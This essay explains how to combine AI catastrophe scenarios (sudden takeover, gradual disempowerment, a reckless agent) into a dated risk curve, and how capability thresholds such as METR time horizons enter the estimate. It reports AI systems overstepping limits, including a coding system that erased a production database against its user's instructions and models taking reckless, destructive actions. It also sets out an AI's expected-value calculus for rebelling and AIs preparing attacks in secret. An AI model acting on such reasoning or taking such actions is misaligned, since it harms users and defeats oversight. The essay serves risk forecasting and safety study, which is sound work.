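# Combining several AI misalignment scenarios with different capability thresholds into one dated risk curve

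## The three scenarios and the risk curve they feed

Researchers have described in detail several ways AI could cause a catastrophe. AI systems could seize power, people could gradually lose influence as machines take over their work, or a single AI system could do enormous damage pursuing a scheme that is unlikely to work. Each scenario assumes a different level of AI capability, so each becomes a danger at a different date. To estimate the overall risk by a given year, a forecaster has to combine the scenarios, which is harder than adding up their probabilities.

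Suppose a government adviser has to state the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2035 and consults three specialists. One studies seizures of power by AI and answers 10%. Another studies the slow replacement of people in the economy and the state and answers 8%. The third worries about an unstable AI doing something drastic and answers 5%. Even if each specialist is right, the sum of 23% can be wrong. Two of them may have pictured some of the same futures. All three may have raised their figures for one shared reason, such as a belief that nobody will learn to control AI in time. And an early catastrophe of one kind removes later ones from the count, because a world that loses control in 2031 cannot lose it again in 2034.

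The specialists all worry about misaligned AI, which in the broadest sense means AI with goals that people would not want it to have. That definition is far too broad. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument that AI will seek power, gives the example of a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The system counts as misaligned, but it is not worth worrying about. The argument for catastrophe needs something much stronger, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting: an agent that treats some kinds of human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. The usual reason for expecting such agents is that people cannot state their values precisely, so during training they reward an AI for stand-in goals that can differ from what they care about. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical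 Priorities* (2026) gives a definition closer to the fear of takeover, counting a model as misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world".

A threat model, or scenario, is a specific account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, including which systems would be involved, what they would do, and how their actions would lead to the harm.

### Sudden takeover

In a sudden takeover, AI systems gain decisive control within a short time, either against human resistance or before anyone can resist. In the best-known version, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a single AI system becomes far more capable than people, so quickly that nobody else can catch up. This gives it what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, an edge "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Even an ordinary goal could motivate a takeover,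 because money, computing power and protection from shutdown help with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence.

In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith explains why the argument is so straightforward in this extreme case. An AI that can win easily doesn't need to consider the consequences of failure. If it has very many ways to win, it can also choose one that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. A slight preference for having power is then enough to decide its choice. Without an easy win, each of these points becomes an open question about the particular AI's motives.

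Carlsmith finds an easy win by the first superintelligent AI "disturbingly plausible" if AI abilities rise very fast, but not obvious, because other AI systems nearly as capable would already exist, some of them guarding it, and rival developers would be close behind. He is less hopeful about a broader class of dangers, in which several AI systems coordinate, or act separately at about the same time, and people cannot stop them all. Holden Karnofsky also has multiple AI systems in mind. In *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity* he argues that if today's development methods lead directly to powerful enough systems, disaster is likely unless developers take specific countermeasures. All of these scenarios assume that AI systems, alone or together, are capable enough to have a real chance of winning, which is a lot to assume.

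### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could permanently lose their influence without a coup and without anyone, human or machine, planning it. They observe that economies, cultures and states have stayed roughly responsive to human interests partly because they cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI replaces human labor and thought, these institutions depend less on people's cooperation, and deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice also weaken somewhat. Losses in one area speed up losses in another. For example, a state that draws most of its revenue from automated firms has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those firms have more money to shape what citizens read.

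Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described a related drift in the first part of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they cannot. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to train one to persuade voters than to help them find out what is true. As such systems take over more decisions, society gets better at hitting targets that resemble what people want, while human reasoning has less and less influence on society's direction.

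Misalignment has a looser meaning in this scenario than in Thorstad's definition. Each AI might do what its owner asks, with the harm coming from their combined effect. The scenario also has no obvious start or end date, which makes it hard to place on a calendar, and it overlaps with the previous one. In the second part of Christiano's essay, AI systems that have learned to seek influence spread through the economy and then, during some crisis, stop cooperating all at once. Specialists could classify this story as gradual disempowerment because of its long run-up or as a takeover because of how it ends.

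### The reckless agent

The third scenario is easiest to define by what other writing on AI power-seeking leaves out. In Carlsmith's framework, an AI deciding whether to rebel, or "go rogue", chooses between its best rogue plan and its best non-rogue plan. He compares the AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system and take $10 million, with even odds of getting away with it. She has to weigh how much she likes her job, wants the money, dislikes lying and stealing, and wants to avoid prison.

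The comparison comes down to a short inequality, if one accepts Carlsmith's simplification that the AI reasons roughly by expected value. Let *S* be the value that the AI places on a successful rebellion, after subtracting its distaste for the steps along the way. Let *F* be the value that it places on a failed attempt, *N* the value of its best alternative to rebelling, and *p* its own estimate of the chance of success. It rebels if

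*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*, which is the same as *p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

With *S* = 100, *N* = 60 and *F* = 0, the AI attempts a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%.

When Carlsmith first laid out this framework, he assumed that an AI which tries to take over does so rationally, meaning that it sees at least some realistic chance of success and its estimate of the odds is decently calibrated. He added that one could relax these assumptions. Doing so gives the reckless agent, an AI that takes drastic harmful action despite a poor chance of reaching its goal, because it misjudges the odds or ignores the consequences. "Reckless agent" is a descriptive label, since the literature has not settled on a term.

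Misjudged odds change *p*. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) simulated a thousand hostile AIs secretly preparing to attack humanity. Each one estimates how many years of preparation it needs for an 80% chance of victory. The estimates scatter around the right answer, ten years, with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack comes from the AI with the lowest estimate. Over many runs, the most common time for that attack was about 3.8 years, when the attacker was far from ready. With ten AIs, it was about 7.5 years. With three, there was a fair chance that the first attacker had prepared for long enough.

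titotal offers these figures as an illustration, and they depend on the thousand guesses being separate ones. Copies of the same model would probably make similar estimates, so a thousand AIs might amount to a handful of independent guesses, and the effect would shrink accordingly. Training may also weed out some bad forecasters, because an overconfident system does poorly at any task with quick feedback. It's hard to see how training would provide such feedback on the question of whether humanity can defend itself against a particular plot. titotal also describes an expected-utility maximizer that knows its odds are a million to one and attacks anyway, because the prize is so large. Strictly speaking that agent misjudges nothing, but it would act just as early as one that did.

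An AI that ignores some consequences of failure has a different *F*. If the AI in the example loses almost nothing by failing, so that *F* is 50 instead of 0, the chance of success it needs falls from 60% to 20%. At *F* = 60, any chance is enough. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes a kind of AI that partly fits this case. A fitness-seeker's motives center on doing well in training and evaluation, for example by getting a high reward on its current task. Such an AI often has no later opportunity to wait for, and it may care too little about the future to mind if developers catch it afterwards. But it wants little, and developers can usually satisfy it with few resources, so most fitness-seekers would not gamble on a takeover early on. Redwood Research expects them to seize power directly mainly once force has become the most reliable way to get what they want.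 By then, their chance of success would no longer be low.

Something like this disposition already appears in practice. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a safety report by the AI company Anthropic, records rare incidents in which the model took "reckless excessive measures" to complete a difficult task. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of that report, Anthropic uses "reckless" for behavior that ignores common-sense or explicitly stated safety constraints. Anthropic writes that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes engages in "reckless or destructive actions". These lapses happened during assigned work and are very far from an attempt to overthrow a government, but they make it harder to assume that a capable system will always consider the consequences before acting.

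Some researchers hope to train AIs to be risk-averse instead. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a misaligned AI that values each extra unit of resources less than the last. If rebelling gave an AI an even chance of controlling everything, and it valued resources in proportion to their quantity, it would want half the universe to stay loyal. The risk-averse AI would settle for much less.

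titotal's own conclusion was fairly cheerful. Premature attacks would mostly fail, and they would frighten governments into action before a competent attacker came along. But an attack can fail at its purpose and still do terrible harm. In the story that titotal tells to illustrate the idea, an AI that is supposed to be designing perfume releases an engineered virus; the plan doesn't work, and the outbreak kills several thousand people anyway. A worse virus from an equally foolish agent would be a catastrophe by anyone's definition. The reckless agent needs only the ability to do immense damage. A sudden takeover requires the ability to win, and that is why the reckless agent may become a danger sooner.

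### Hazard, thresholds and trajectories

Each of the specialists in the opening example gave a probability "by the end of 2035", which is one point on a risk curve. A risk curve gives, for each date, the probability that the catastrophe has happened by then. It can flatten but cannot go down, because anything that has happened by 2032 has also happened by 2035.

The steepness of the curve depends on the hazard, the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, given that it has not happened before. Suppose the hazard is 5% every year. The curve stands at 5% after one year. In the second year only 95% of possible histories are still free of catastrophe, so that year adds 5% of 95%, or 4.75 points. The additions keep shrinking in the same way:

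| Year | Catastrophe-free at the start of the year | Added during the year | Risk curve at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.0 points | 5.0% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 4.8 points | 9.8% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 4.5 points | 14.3% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 4.1 points | 22.6% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 3.2 points | 40.1% |

At a constant hazard of 5% a year, the cumulative risk after ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, whereas adding the yearly hazards would give 50%. If the hazard varies, the cumulative risk after *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ), where *h*ᵢ is the hazard in year *i* and 1 − *h*ᵢ is the chance of avoiding the event that year.

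There is little reason to expect a constant hazard from AI, because a scenario adds nothing to the risk curve until AI is able to carry it out. A scenario's capability threshold is the level of AI ability, or the range of levels, at which it becomes feasible. If the 5% annual hazard begins only in year five, the total risk after ten years is about 26%. Crossing the threshold does not by itself cause the catastrophe. The hazard from then on depends on whether anyone builds and deploys systems with that ability, what those systems aim at, and how good the defenses are.

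Nobody knows when AI will cross a given threshold. A capability trajectory is one possible path of AI ability over calendar time, and a timeline forecast is a set of such paths with a probability for each. AI might cross the takeover threshold in 2028 on a fast trajectory and in 2037 on a slow one. In the slow case, sudden takeover would contribute nothing to the adviser's figure for 2035. All the scenarios share the same trajectory, so fast progress tends to bring all their crossing dates forward.

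### Any route or every step

In the adviser's question, a catastrophe happens if AI takes over suddenly, people gradually lose influence, or a reckless agent does something terrible. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this kind of model disjunctive because any one of several conditions is enough for disaster. The total risk is therefore at least as large as the largest single risk, which is 10% in the adviser's case, and no larger than the sum of the three, which is 23%. The exact figure depends on how often more than one of the catastrophes happens in the same future.

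In a conjunctive model every condition has to hold, so the total probability can't exceed that of the least likely condition. The standard example is Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which sets out six steps to catastrophe by 2070. Developers become able to build powerful planning agents at an acceptable cost (65%); they have strong reasons to do so (80%); safe agents are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%); some of the dangerous ones seek power on a large scale (65%); they go on to disempower nearly everyone (40%); and the result is an existential catastrophe (95%). Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The product of the six percentages is about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%.

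Each of the adviser's scenarios is a chain of steps like Carlsmith's, and the total risk is the chance that at least one chain completes. A low probability for one chain therefore doesn't show that the total is low. The scenarios can also overlap. Carlsmith doesn't consider a sudden or concentrated jump in AI ability essential to his argument, so his six steps cover slow takeovers by many systems as well as fast ones by a single system. An adviser who added a separate estimate for sudden takeover to Carlsmith's estimate for 2070 would count many of the same futures twice.

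## What counts as the catastrophe and when it happens

The adviser cannot tell how much the three specialists' answers overlap until all three mean the same thing by "catastrophe". The third specialist's "something drastic", for example, could mean almost anything. To put the answers on a risk curve, the adviser also needs a rule for dating each event.

Public estimates also differ in the outcome and period they cover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) lists several well-known ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei may be no more pessimistic than Hubinger,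 since a future can go really badly without everyone dying, and averaging the three estimates would not give the probability of any one outcome.

### Four outcomes

Extinction means that no humans are left alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that showing AI could do terrible damage is not enough to justify a claim of extinction. People live all over the world in very different conditions, and some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

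In a takeover with survivors, people live under the rule of AI systems. Paul Christiano defines a takeover as a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people. He thinks this could happen without anyone dying and that the result might not be terrible, though he expects it to be pretty bad on average.

People could also permanently lose their influence without any AI system being in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, with no realistic way to regain it. People might stay alive and even prosper. An AI takeover that leaves survivors also fits this definition, so a forecaster who wants separate categories has to limit disempowerment to futures in which no AI governs.

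The last outcome is large but recoverable harm. Sienicki and Sienicki count a disaster as recoverable if people survive, keep or can rebuild enough of civilization, and can still make meaningful choices about their future. The rebuilt civilization doesn't have to look like today's.

Depending on the writer, "loss of control" can mean any of the four outcomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ends its review of earlier work by calling the discussion "both diverse and divided". In a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) graded scenarios by severity (how many people are harmed and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop once it has begun). They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 publications, but only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage.

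The mildest degree, Deviation, covers harm that is easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. One example is a coding system that erased a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Bounded loss of control, which includes 8 of the 12 scenarios, causes great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at enormous cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects everyone. It includes the other 4 scenarios, all of which end in extinction.

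These degrees separate recoverable from irrecoverable disasters well, but they are a poor guide to the other outcomes. Stix and colleagues use the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so their scales cannot represent an event that does little economic damage but lasts forever, such as a takeover that left people well fed. They also leave human disempowerment out of their report because its nature is uncertain.

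Each of the adviser's scenarios can lead to more than one outcome. A successful takeover ends human control by definition and may also kill people, while a failed attempt does recoverable harm. Gradual disempowerment most directly causes a permanent loss of influence with people still alive, but it could also lead to deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which people who lose their jobs to AI can no longer afford what they need to survive. A reckless agent will usually cause harm that people can recover from, though a bad enough weapon could kill nearly everyone.

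The definition of catastrophe affects the adviser's arithmetic. Suppose that only one in five of the third specialist's drastic acts would be irrecoverable. On a curve for irrecoverable catastrophes, that specialist's 5% becomes 1%, and the highest possible total falls from 23% to 19%. If the adviser instead wanted the risk of any AI disaster that kills a million people, the 5% might stay, but a bloodless takeover would no longer count, and neither would most of the second specialist's 8%. Both questions are sensible, but the irrecoverable outcomes are the ones to count for an adviser worried about the end of human control.

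### Christiano's sum

In April 2023 Christiano published estimates that show how to add up several outcomes without counting any future twice. He called the estimates best guesses that changed from day to day, and told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labor obsolete.

He started with the chance of takeover, which he put at 22%. This included a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, counting any takeover before human mental work is basically obsolete. It also included a 7% chance that those systems don't take over but build smarter AI, and a takeover happens later. The 7% is a share of all futures. Among the 85% in which the human-built systems don't take over, the chance of a later takeover is 7/85, or about 8%. Adding that 8% to the 15% would slightly overstate the total.

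He added 9% to the 22% to cover most humans dying for reasons other than a takeover, such as more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct result of AI or during the rapid change that follows it. He added another 15% for humanity irreversibly ruining its future in some other way during that period, for example by people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. The total is 46% within ten years of powerful AI.

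| Outcome within ten years of powerful AI | Probability | Part in which most humans die |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover (15% + 7%) | 22% | 11% |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | 9% |
| Another irreversible failure | 15% | 0% |
| Total | 46% | 20% |

The rows can be added because each one excludes the futures counted in the rows above it. Christiano also gave a 20% chance that most humans die, but the 46% already includes this, as 11% from takeovers and the 9% from other causes. Adding the 20% to the 22% for takeover would count 11 points twice, so the chance of a takeover or mass death is 22% + 20% − 11% = 31%.

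Going by Christiano's examples, the 9% and the 15%, which make up more than half of the 46%, have little to do with misaligned AI. They come mostly from what people do to each other and to themselves while technology changes quickly. A curve for misalignment should therefore start from the 22%. Even then, the boundaries don't quite match the adviser's three scenarios. If a reckless agent killed most people without gaining power, that future would belong in the 9%. Christiano also defines takeover without specifying how quickly AI comes to govern, so the 22% includes any gradual disempowerment that ends in rule by AI. It therefore probably overlaps with the second specialist's 8%.

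Two other choices affect the total. Christiano defined "most humans" as more than half, but in the sum he labeled the 9% as extinction. He later explained that he had assumed the probabilities of these two outcomes were very similar. A forecaster who thinks humanity could recover from losing 60% of its people would move some of that 9% to recoverable harm. Christiano also has no entry for futures that fit none of his categories, so any bad future he failed to imagine is counted in the remaining 54%, together with the good ones. A reader who replied with their own estimates set aside 33% for futures outside their categories.

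Christiano's ten-year period also starts when powerful AI arrives, so his 46% can't be dated without a forecast of that arrival. If powerful AI arrives in 2030, the period ends in 2040. The 46% is also conditional on people trying to prevent the worst. With no effort to avoid a takeover, he thought the 15% would be more like 50%.

In his *personal statement on joining the openai board*, published in September 2026, he described a meaningful risk that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which he estimated at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The 15% matches his 2023 figure for takeover by human-built AI, but that figure was for a different event and had no calendar date, while the new one covers the three years to September 2029. He still distinguishes loss of control from mass death, writing that if control is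 lost, "most people could die".

The two new figures have dates, so they are points on a risk curve. They imply a 96% chance of no catastrophe by the end of the first year and an 85% chance by the end of the third. The probability of catastrophe in the second or third year, given none in the first, is therefore 1 − 0.85/0.96, or about 11.5%. That is roughly 6% a year, so the estimates imply a hazard that rises from 4% in the first year. Christiano warned that he has no model that produces precise or stable numbers, and it would be a mistake to read much into the difference between 4% and 6%.

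### When the catastrophe happens

Most writing about AI catastrophe imagines an event with an obvious date. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive type of risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or ruins its prospects for good. She contrasts it with an accumulative type, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

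Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated disinformation has made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices have given criminals a foothold everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments that no longer trust each other fail to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society in better shape would presumably have repaired its grids and recovered from the attack.

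Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the global spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since the world recovered from the pandemic. Much of the damage in her scenario comes from people misusing AI, so only part of the accumulative risk belongs on a curve for misaligned AI.

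Her accumulative type also differs from gradual disempowerment, although *Dimensional Characterization* treats them together. That paper defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions that ends in a critical event, then uses a gradual disempowerment scenario to model it. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that needs no such event. An accumulative catastrophe can be dated to the blackout, whereas gradual disempowerment might have no clear date.

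Stix and colleagues describe a state of vulnerability that can precede any visible harm. In this state, an AI system has, or could get by itself, enough ability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as a catalyst appears. The catalyst is either misalignment or what they call pure malfunction, an error unrelated to the system's goals. People might create the state by giving AI wide powers in sensitive places, or an AI might create it by getting around its restrictions. The harm can follow at once or stay "suspended", for example while a system quietly accumulates resources.

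The start of a state of vulnerability is closer to the point at which the hazard rises above zero than to the date of the catastrophe, because the world might still get out of that state. Stix and colleagues think that most paths from there eventually lead to loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that a catalyst will never appear. Their conclusion depends on safeguards failing to improve fast enough, which is plausible but needs its own argument. If the annual hazard stays at 1%, the total risk climbs toward 100% over the centuries. If the hazard starts at 1% and halves every year as safeguards improve, the total never exceeds about 2%.

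For gradual disempowerment, a forecaster could date the catastrophe to when the process starts, when it becomes irreversible, or when people notice that they have lost control. The start is the hardest to defend. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. None of these decisions is clearly the first. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that people who delegate decisions may still be able to take them back.

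The second date is the point of no return, which Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) defined in *The date of AI Takeover* as the day when the people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He argued that this is the date that matters for planning, and that it could come years before any obvious milestone. In one of his examples, many narrow AI systems have become part of the economy, and economic and political pressure prevents anyone from changing course. In another, AI persuasion tools have split the public into such entrenched camps that serious discussion of AI risk is no longer possible.

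A hypothetical example shows how much the definition of the catastrophe matters. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely futures. In twenty of them, governments and firms begin handing major decisions to AI systems in 2027. In ten of these, people reverse the process by 2030. In the other ten, it becomes irreversible in 2032, because the food supply and the payment system would by then collapse without the AI systems that run them. Nobody notices, because nobody tries to remove the systems. In seven of these ten futures, a new government tries in 2040 and finds that it can't. In the other three, the AI systems openly seize power in 2036. The remaining eighty futures have no catastrophe.

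| Date used for the catastrophe | Risk by end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the process (2027) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Point of no return (2032) | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Visible loss of control (2036 or 2040) | 0% | 0% | 3% | 10% |

Dating the catastrophe by its start doubles the final risk, because it also counts the ten futures in which people recovered, and a risk curve can't go back down. The other two rules give the same total by 2040 but mostly different figures before then. For 2035, one gives 10% and the other 0% for the same futures.

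The choice of date also changes which catastrophe comes first. If the forecaster dates by visible loss of control, sudden takeover comes first, in 2036 in three futures, and gradual disempowerment comes later in the other seven. If the forecaster dates by the point of no return, all ten futures are cases of gradual disempowerment in 2032, and the 2036 takeover happens after humans have already lost control. A government that set its priorities by the visible dates would prepare for a sudden takeover first.

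For most sudden takeovers, the choice of rule makes little difference to a curve drawn in years, because the seizure and the last chance to prevent it would be close together. But the AIs in titotal's simulation prepared in secret for years. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, a misaligned superhuman system is about to be deployed, nobody knows how to align it, and other developers are about to build their own. It could already be too late to prevent a takeover, although none has happened yet. A forecaster should use the same rule for every scenario, because otherwise one may appear to come first only because of how it was dated.

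### Forecasting a date that nobody can observe

One objection to using the point of no return is that nobody can observe it. Whether control was still recoverable in 2032 depends on what would have happened if people had tried to recover it. If nobody tried, there is no outcome to observe. A failed attempt in 2033 wouldn't answer the question either, because people may just have done it badly. Forecasters could therefore never settle a bet on the date.

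A reader of Kokotajlo's essay raised a related difficulty with the example of a falling ball. If someone tries to stop the ball with a net that breaks when hit too hard, the moment when it becomes too late depends on the strength of the net, so the ball has no point of no return independent of the net. Similarly, a protest movement might run out of options years before an alliance of governments does. Kokotajlo agreed, and answered that he had defined the point relative to a particular group and its current influence.

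A forecast of the point of no return therefore has to specify whose efforts count and how low their chance of success must be. A usable definition might be the first year in which the best realistic effort by the major governments would have less than a 10% chance of restoring human control. The 10% cutoff is arbitrary, but changing it would move the date only slightly if the chance of success fell from 50% to 2% within four years. If the chance declined slowly over twenty years, a different cutoff could move the date by a decade, and the forecaster would do better to give a range.

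With a definition like that, it may still be possible to estimate the date even though nobody can observe it, just as a doctor can use later symptoms to estimate when a patient caught an infection. For disempowerment, the evidence would come from smaller attempts at reversal. If cities and companies that try to replace their AI systems with people find each year that it takes longer and costs more, the chance of a large-scale reversal is probably falling as well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect the decline until they have already ceded authority, but suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting could reveal it earlier. Kulveit and colleagues make it a research priority to find the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, but nobody yet has a reliable way to locate them.

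Forecasts of when the point of no return will pass are hard to check. Someone who says in 2027 that the chance of passing it by 2032 is 10% won't find out in 2032 how good the estimate was. One remedy is to publish a second curve for visible loss of control, which people can eventually compare with events. The gap between the two curves is then a forecast of how long a loss of control would go unnoticed. In the invented case, the gap is eight years in seven of the lost futures and four years in the other three.

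## How capable AI must be for each scenario

To find out when each scenario starts to add risk, the adviser asks each specialist how capable the AI would have to be. The takeover specialist may describe a system that can outplan governments. The specialist on gradual disempowerment may describe one that does ordinary office work well and costs very little to run. The third specialist may say that an AI with access to the wrong control system and no sense of proportion would be enough. The adviser can't place these answers on a single scale because they describe different kinds of ability, and the third partly describes a lack of ability.

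### Ability, access and defenses

Carter Musheno writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An AI that draws up brilliant plans for a coup weakens no constraint if nobody will carry them out.

Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, used similar reasoning to question the focus on superintelligence. A superintelligent system would surely have the abilities a takeover requires, but Sotala pointed out that an AI with only those abilities would also be dangerous. He called these abilities "crucial capabilities", and his main candidates were social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

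How good an AI must be at any of these depends on its opponents. The stronger the world's biological defenses, the more skill in biological warfare an AI needs to pose a major risk. In some positions, an AI would need hardly any special skill. Sotala compares this to the person who controls a nuclear power's arsenal, who could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. A threshold can therefore move even if AI doesn't improve. Better network security raises it, and giving AI systems control of power grids lowers it.

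Each of the adviser's scenarios depends on a different mix of these things. A sudden takeover depends mostly on peak ability, meaning how good the best systems are at strategy and technology, since they have to beat whoever resists. Gradual disempowerment depends on how cheaply and widely AI can do ordinary work. A brilliant AI that cost a million dollars an hour would replace very few people. The reckless agent scenario requires an AI with access to something dangerous, the freedom to act without approval, and judgement poor enough to misuse them.

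### TakeOverBench and the 40-hour figure

The website TakeOverBench connects takeover scenarios directly with test results. Otto (2026) announced it in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* on behalf of PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, two organizations that warn about the dangers of AI. The site uses nine dangerous capabilities listed in the 2023 paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks*: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (an AI knowing what it is and whether it is in a test) and self-proliferation (escaping and keeping copies of itself running). Each of the site's four scenarios requires some of these capabilities.

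| TakeOverBench scenario | Capabilities it requires |
|---|---|
| AI uses weapons of mass destruction | Seven, including cyber-offense and self-proliferation |
| AI persuades and manipulates people on a large scale | Six, including cyber-offense and self-proliferation |
| AIs in powerful positions collude | Long-horizon planning, situational awareness, political strategy |
| AI rapidly improves itself | AI development |

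*AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* claims that such scenarios become possible once AI has the listed capabilities. One of these is political strategy, but the list doesn't specify whether an AI must be as good at it as a student, as good as a senator, or better than anyone who has ever lived. The site's makers acknowledged at launch that nobody knows exactly where the red lines are.

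The tests are also an uneven guide to AI capabilities. An April 2026 copy of TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* listed the best AI's scores as 85% for situational awareness and 23% for political strategy, which the site measures with a forecasting test. The 68% score for self-proliferation was 13 months old. The page had no test for deception, which is surely one of the more useful abilities for a scheming AI.

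For long-horizon planning, TakeOverBench relies on METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI is likely to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. TakeOverBench first set its 100% mark at a horizon of 8 hours. In the comments on the announcement, someone writing for METR objected that METR did not consider 8 hours enough for a takeover and that its "working lower bound" was 40 hours.

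When another reader asked whether this was METR's official view, the commenter softened it to an initial guess at a warning level for two other developments: rogue replication, in which AI spreads copies of itself outside human control, and a tenfold "uplift" in what people can get done. The commenter didn't know the exact reasoning behind 40 hours but drew a comparison with human founders, who can't really start viable companies on plans that take only about a week of work. To do the equivalent with a 40-hour horizon while constantly evading detection, an AI would have to make good use of its advantages and overcome many of its present weaknesses.

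One of the site's researchers agreed that 8 hours was somewhat arbitrary, and the site switched to 40 hours on 29 January, a week after its launch. In the April copy, the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 12%, which corresponds to a horizon of about 4.8 hours and would have been 60% on the old scale. A visitor who came back after a week could have concluded that a takeover had become much less likely, although only the guessed threshold had changed.

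The 12% figure can also make the 40-hour mark look further away than it is. Going from 4.8 hours to 40 takes about three doublings, or roughly a year if horizons double every four months, the pace that Newsroom America (2026) gives in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*.

### What a time horizon can measure

By spring 2026, METR was running out of difficult tasks for its tests. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is 40% on TakeOverBench's scale, and a model could have reached 40 hours without METR being able to confirm it.

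The figures also depend more and more on how METR analyzes its data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and finds that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time people need for them rises from 2 minutes to 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

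In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. If he is right, a forecaster who sets a threshold at 40 hours can't tell from the numbers alone whether a model at 20 hours is halfway there or most of the way.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a computer can check. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model with a 40-hour horizon in programming might have a horizon of minutes in another skill that a takeover requires, such as winning over generals.

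On 20 November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, which relies on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

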